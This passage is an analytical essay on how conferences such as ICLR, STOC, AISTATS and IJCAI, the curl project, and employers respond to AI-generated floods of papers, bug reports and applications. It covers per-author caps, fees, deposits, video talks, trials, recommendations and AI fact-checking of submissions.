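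Neither rule could have reduced the total much. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before. About 20% of that year's papers had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several. So the one-paper rule would have affected at most 8% of submissions. The papers without a qualified reviewer were weaker on average. The organizers rejected a quarter of them before review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate.

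The one-paper rule also gives qualified reviewers an opportunity to sell their names as co-authors. A reviewer with two papers of their own could add their name to 18 strangers' papers without exceeding the other cap. Paper mills already sell places on author lists. ICLR's organizers say they are watching for such deals and ask researchers to report them.

### STOC's five papers and a video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further for its 2027 edition by limiting each author to five papers, making authors' names public, and posting every submission online. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people produce papers on important problems without understanding the problems or the results, and it describes the new rules as experiments.

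Publishing the submissions puts authors' reputations at risk if they send in unfinished or careless work. It also lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. But an author without a reputation has less to lose, and reviewers who see authors' names may be kinder to famous ones.

The two previous editions of STOC received about 800 submissions each. Its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In early November 2026, STOC's public list contained 1,665.

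The rules may still have reduced submissions, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR. But the result shows that a cap per person can do little to limit the total. 333 people writing alone could have produced all 1,665 papers without exceeding the limit of five each. If AI lets many people write two papers instead of one, submissions can double while almost everyone stays under five.

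The list also predates the November 16 deadline for STOC's most demanding requirement, a video. The *Author Video Instructions* asked for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes with at least one author visible. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, so the number it reviews may be lower.

Unlike caps and flat fees, the video takes more effort from a weak candidate than from a strong one, as Spence's theory requires. An author who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while one who had a model write it has to learn it first. This difference may be shrinking, though. STOC allows authors to use AI to prepare slides and organize the talk, and a model can also write a script for an author to read aloud. Because the talk is recorded, nobody can interrupt to ask why a step works.

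The rule also disadvantages good researchers who present badly or speak little English. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits, although authors can request exceptions and STOC says it ignores production quality. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Watching all 1,665 talks once, at 20 to 30 minutes each, would take between 555 and 833 hours, or up to about eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members if split evenly.

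AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, set its 2027 limit at 12 papers per author. FOCS, another leading theory conference, discussed changes in November 2026, and Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting opinions through *FOCS community survey* until January 4, 2027.

### Charging for extra papers, or removing the prize

A conference can also let authors exceed a limit if they pay. In 2026 IJCAI, a large AI conference, introduced a $100 fee for papers whose authors had also submitted others. An author who thinks a paper has a 20% chance of acceptance will pay if acceptance is worth more than $500. It often is for a well-funded laboratory, or for a researcher whose university pays bonuses for publications, but a student in a poor country might have to withdraw an equally good second paper. The first paper is exempt, so nobody has to pay to take part.

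A refundable deposit would be fairer in one respect. Suppose a conference takes $100 and keeps it only if reviewers judge the paper worthless. If they do so for 2% of serious papers and 90% of junk, the deposit costs an average of $2 per serious paper and $90 per junk paper. The student still needs $100 up front, and authors have to trust the people who decide whether to return it.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, removed its reward instead of charging a fee. Its developers had paid people who reported security flaws, but stopped at the end of January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports, a large number of them written with AI. Removing a $500 reward costs a cheat with a 0.1% chance of getting it 50 cents on average, and an honest researcher with a 20% chance $100. A $1 fee would have deterred the same cheat and cost the researcher far less. But the developers would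 have needed a way to collect fees from strangers around the world, and some volunteers would refuse on principle to pay for the chance to help. Even without a reward, some skilled researchers will keep reporting flaws for the credit, or because they use curl themselves.

### Tests, trials and recommendations

Fees are less useful to employers who no longer trust cover letters, because a fee can reduce the number of applications but doesn't show who can do the job. A live test gives some evidence of that, since the interviewer can ask follow-up questions the candidate hasn't prepared for. A remote candidate can still use a language model on another screen. Testing in person makes that harder but requires travel, which is most expensive for people who live far away or have children to look after.

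Live tests also take as much of the evaluator's time as the candidate's. Jobs on Freelancer.com attracted an average of 51 applicants, so giving each a one-hour test would take 51 hours of the employer's time, for jobs that often pay less than $250. The employer could reasonably test only five, but would probably choose them by reputation, price or keywords, and the other applicants would get no chance to show their ability.

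Trial work also costs the employer money. If three freelancers each do the first 10% of a $250 job, the employer pays $75 and gets one usable start, but sees all three at work. A trial for a permanent job can be hard on candidates who are already employed, since they may have to use their holiday or resign before they know the result. An unpaid trial favours people with savings.

Recommendations require a third person to do part of the work of an application. Judd Kessler, writing for Knowledge at Wharton, argues that it doesn't matter whether a former employer writes a recommendation with AI, because the employer is still vouching for the candidate. In an experiment, Kessler and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young workers a short letter from their summer job supervisor. The letters raised recipients' employment by 4.5% over the next year and their earnings by 4.9% over four years. The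 experiment doesn't show that employers hired better workers. Young people who have never had a job also have no supervisor to ask for a letter.

Kessler also suggests that candidates show interest by meeting employees for coffee or volunteering for an in-person interview. Nobody has time to do this for hundreds of jobs. But it mainly shows who both wants the job and has a free hour, and a single parent working two shifts may want the job just as much.

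### Checking more claims with AI

AI can also reduce the cost of checking what an applicant or author claims. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, use a simple model to argue that conferences should use it for this rather than for imitating human reviewers. Reviewers properly check a fraction q of papers and judge the rest by proxies. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

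1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where r is the variance of the error in the proxies divided by the variance of true value.

Suppose a committee can properly check 800 papers. If it receives 800, q is 1 and the scores are perfect. If it receives 1,665, q falls to 0.48, and with r equal to 1 the formula gives a correlation of 0.89. This is too high because the formula averages the two kinds of judgement for every paper, while in the situation You and colleagues describe, each paper gets either a proper check or none. The term (1 − q) should therefore not be squared, which lowers the correlation to 0.81.

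The model also covers how authors respond. Suppose that, without any checks, an hour spent making a paper look impressive brings 1.5 times the reward of the first hour of real research. Authors will then do some real research only if reviewers check more than a third of papers. You and colleagues conclude that peer review will collapse if submissions keep growing exponentially and the capacity to check them does not. This conclusion follows from the model, but the model leaves out authors who care whether they are right and reviewers who check the most doubtful papers rather than a random sample.

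An AI that predicts reviewers' scores doesn't increase q, and it gives authors another proxy to aim at. You et al. cite a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in which a language model helped authors complete a checklist. Authors complied better, but they could satisfy the model with made-up justifications. An AI that reruns an experiment or checks a proof makes false claims riskier, and the burden falls mostly on the people who make them. Its mistakes, however, burden honest authors. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 1,665 papers, about 83 groups of authors would have to defend correct work.

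For 2027, AISTATS is trying an AI review of every submission. The review looks for factual errors and gives no score or recommendation, and the human reviewers see it together with the authors' response. The year before, the STOC organizers offered authors an optional automated review of their papers. Authors who use such a tool before submitting can correct honest mistakes, which saves reviewers time, but a careless author can also keep revising until the tool reports no more errors.

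Fact-checking doesn't filter out papers that are correct but unimportant. ICLR's organizers distinguish a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective, from its significance, which depends on what researchers in the field care about. They think current AI systems choose research questions badly even when the answers are right. If AI makes correct papers easy to write and check, reviewers will still have to decide which are worth reading.
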